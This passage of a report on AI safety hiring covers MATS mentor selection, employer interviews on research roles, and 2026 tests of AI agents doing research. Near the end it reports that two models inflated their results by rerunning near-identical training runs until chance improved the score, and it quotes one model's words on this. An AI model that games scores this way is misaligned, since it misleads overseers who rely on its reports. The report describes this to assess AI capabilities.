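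The process does leave room for unpopular work. For one summer programme, 275 people applied to be mentors and about 30 advisers reviewed them. Kidd told Haimes that MATS accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40% and turned away about 80% overall. It therefore chose about half of its 55 or so mentors from the middle of the rankings, using its own records of returning mentors and a list of agendas it wanted to boost. Kidd thought a portfolio might include about 20 "moonshot bets", which together could make up a large part of it. He had also worried since the early programmes about steering the field in the wrong direction, because a growing programme's early research priorities can have lasting effects.

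Kidd made a similar bet when he gave $25,000 of Manifund money to PIBBSS, another research programme. He did so because PIBBSS mainly supported speculative basic research, which might prove critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected. He estimated that about half of the technical research at MATS was also basic, but he counted interpretability as basic, which Tsvi would probably not accept.

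The weaker part of the system is how MATS checks whether it chose well. It counts how many alumni join good organisations, but Kidd told Haimes that MATS asks the same committee which organisations and agendas are best. It can also look at what Coefficient Giving funds, which he called only a somewhat independent check. If the experts shared a blind spot, these measures probably wouldn't reveal it. MATS also tracks citations and whether research influences policy, but Kidd acknowledged that it was hard to tell what would have happened without the programme.

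## Did the ranking hold as AI took over more of the work?

Technical AI safety organisations still preferred Iterators in the last quarter of 2025, but they wanted people who needed little supervision, and they expected AI to take over much of an Iterator's daily work. John Teichman found this when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders that quarter for a MATS Research follow-up to the 2024 report.

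"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" described the main difficulty as a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even a well-funded organisation can grow only as fast as its senior researchers can take on juniors and mentor them well. Employers therefore looked for experienced people who could set their own research agendas and contribute immediately. Because a poor hire would waste scarce senior time, employers trusted their own or a colleague's experience of working with a candidate more than papers or interviews.

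This helps explain why fellowships matter so much for hiring, since they let a mentor watch someone work for months. But some interviewees found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials just to assess candidates. These would produce less research but let an employer screen four or five times as many people.

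Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to grow, but internal limits on headcount stopped them. Scaling labs divide safety work into research and implementation. Implementers build safety measures into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, so newcomers from fellowships compete for only some of the safety jobs there.

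Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance, which the 2024 report had left out. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

### Why automation might favour judgement

Teichman calls the reasoning behind this forecast the "Automation Paradox". AI agents had begun to write whole software features, and some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed bad designs and had the agents correct them. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agents wrote, which left tangled code for someone else to rewrite. This made good judgement more valuable and the ability to carry out well-defined tasks less valuable. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

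The argument for Connectors goes further. Suppose a team has twelve good ideas and each takes a month to test, which adds up to a year's work. If agents cut each test to three days, the team finishes in about five weeks and then has to wait for its next good idea.

How soon this happens depends on the length of the list. yams's guess that each agenda could absorb more than a hundred Iterators suggests the list is very long. Judgement could also become less valuable in one respect if experiments become much easier to run. A team that can easily test all twelve ideas doesn't need anyone to choose the best three, but it still needs to know which ones worked. The need for human judgement would then depend largely on how well AI can evaluate its own results.

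Iterators need judgement too. In the comments on his study, Teichman wrote that labs wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". The forecast therefore seems to be as much about higher standards for Iterators as about a switch to Connectors. Kidd described Iterators similarly in early 2026. When Haimes passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals but needed lawyers, Kidd replied that an Iterator forms original hypotheses within an existing paradigm, as he had done as a doctoral student in physics. He added that the people running labs still told him they had more ideas than they could pursue.

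It is less clear how newcomers will acquire this judgement, which Kidd told Haimes comes mainly from practice. If organisations hire fewer juniors because agents run the routine experiments, fewer people will get paid to practise, and the shortage of senior researchers could get worse. But newcomers can also use agents to run many more experiments, which might help those who think carefully about the results learn faster.

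### Comparing the two rounds of interviews

The two studies are too different to show a trend precisely. Teichman, who had not led the first, conducted and analysed all the interviews in the second. Some of his 23 interviews concerned governance, so fewer than 23 bear on technical research. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field, and they ranged from labs and think tanks to government bodies. Neither study gives tallies, so a change in emphasis could reflect a change in employers' views, different interviewees or a different interviewer.

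The second study also has no ranking by type of employer, so it doesn't show whether growing organisations still preferred Amplifiers. The 2024 report describes Connectors as people who link theory to experiment, while the second study describes them as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is closer to what the 2024 report's critics wanted. An employer who expects to need more Connectors in one sense may not need more in the other.

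An EA Forum reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, since it would be bad if the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared. Teichman answered that MATS had not specifically assessed this. His impression was that the three types were still useful and that the emphasis was shifting, and he suggested checking the new predictions in two years. Until someone does, the continued preference for Iterators deserves more weight than the forecast about Connectors, because employers know whom they are trying to hire now but have no published record of predicting their later needs.

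### Many trainees and few supervisors

The shortage of supervisors looks worse given the number of people in training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If all of them became Iterators, the field would need 200 to 500 more managers for that year's graduates alone, at yams's rate of five to ten Iterators per manager. The real need would be smaller, because some people attend more than one fellowship and others leave the field, but still large.

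Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but they may not be finding the best people. Staff who face thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, so luck probably plays a part. Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for.

Kidd told Haimes that Amplifiers were the "low-hanging fruit" of building the field, meaning that a programme aimed at them could do a lot of good for the effort involved. He still considered them the main hiring need of growing organisations, although few MATS alumni had become Amplifiers. He thought that training for Amplifiers might look radically different from a research fellowship, because Amplifiers get results by helping other people do better work. By then, there were more programmes for founders of AI safety organisations than for Amplifiers.

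The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also called research management a substantial bottleneck in its January 2026 post *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. It thought that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well without being great researchers, and that people who had managed teams of thirty or more were especially useful. It also extended the automation argument to Amplifiers, saying that as AI does more of the work, organisations will need experienced managers to check its output, train colleagues to use it, and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

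Others argued in 2026 that the larger shortage was of generalists, who run programmes, manage operations, recruit staff or found organisations. Research fellowships train far more people than programmes for generalists do. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. An organisation can also be prevented from hiring several researchers because it lacks a head of operations.

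This argument shows that generalists are hard to find, but an additional generalist isn't necessarily more valuable than an additional researcher. Employers may also be partly responsible for the difficulty. A commenter on the review pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of people with organising experience, and suggested that AI safety organisations might be looking in the wrong places. Generalists overlap with Amplifiers, but many generalist jobs require no research experience, so turning more researchers into managers will not solve the problem for a field that is short of both.

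These four sources agree, but they are closer to one well-informed source with some corroboration than to four separate ones, because much of what they say leads back to Kidd and MATS. Kidd managed the 2024 report and gave Teichman guidance and editorial help. 80,000 Hours wrote its post after speaking to him, although it said other leaders had told it similar things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies on Teichman for its account of the shortage of senior researchers, thanks Kidd for feedback, and acknowledges that everything outside its section on grantmaking draws heavily on Kidd and MATS. Its author had been in the field for four months. Some support comes from elsewhere, including research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, and the author's five interviews with senior operations staff.

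### How much of an Iterator's job AI can do

People already expected AI to take over execution first before Teichman's interviews. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reported that AI researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Experiments in 2026 suggest that the researchers were roughly right about engineering, but that their view of ideas was too simple.

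In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional credit for computing. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

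The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the authors', so a lack of ideas was not the main reason. The agents abandoned these hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats when they should have changed course. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

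The agents were good engineers but poor Iterators, in the 2024 report's terms. They could build and run almost anything, but they couldn't tell which experiment should come next or when a result meant they should start again. This supports Teichman's claim that judgement matters more as execution becomes easier. It gives less support to the idea that Connectors will benefit most, because AI was already proposing reasonable hypotheses but lacked a skill that experienced Iterators have.

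The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the same questions. Repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem is less likely to come from one model or its software.

In a different test, run by the research group Epoch AI, execution itself was a problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, although they had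 probably learned about it in training. A Connector with an excellent idea therefore can't yet rely on an AI system to turn it into a finished result.

Both of the original models also exaggerated their success by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, so it doesn't happen every time. But a team that can't predict when it will happen needs someone competent to check everything, and the organisations in Teichman's study were short of such people's time.

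A newer test gave a similar result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) tested AI agents on 25 machine learning research problems. The agents had twelve hours to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell short of the target.

AI does much better when a task comes with a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models train faster, and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. The second task is a recognised problem in AI safety because it resembles people supervising AI more capable than they are. The agents found better methods themselves, so in these experiments AI was already supplying ideas as well as carrying them out. Iterators who work on problems with a clear score therefore seem more replaceable than those who work on open questions. That could matter a good deal to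 MATS if, as Collman argued, researchers are drawn to problems with quick feedback.

AI companies describe more progress than these tests show. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If that is accurate, AI is already supplying some of the judgement that Teichman's interviewees expected to remain scarce. People would still be responsible for the paradigm shifts, which would favour Connectors as Teichman defines them. But the percentage counts all decisions equally, and the few that people still make may be the most important.

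It is less certain whether the same would hold for alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expect self-improving AI to find new ways of aligning models, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep pace with other abilities. All these results may also soon be out of date. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

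Epoch has also tested whether AI could replace its own staff. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted eleven tasks from work at Epoch, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Their verdict was "not yet". Epoch studies trends in AI and is not mainly an alignment laboratory, but after testing the models it was still recruiting, including for research jobs.
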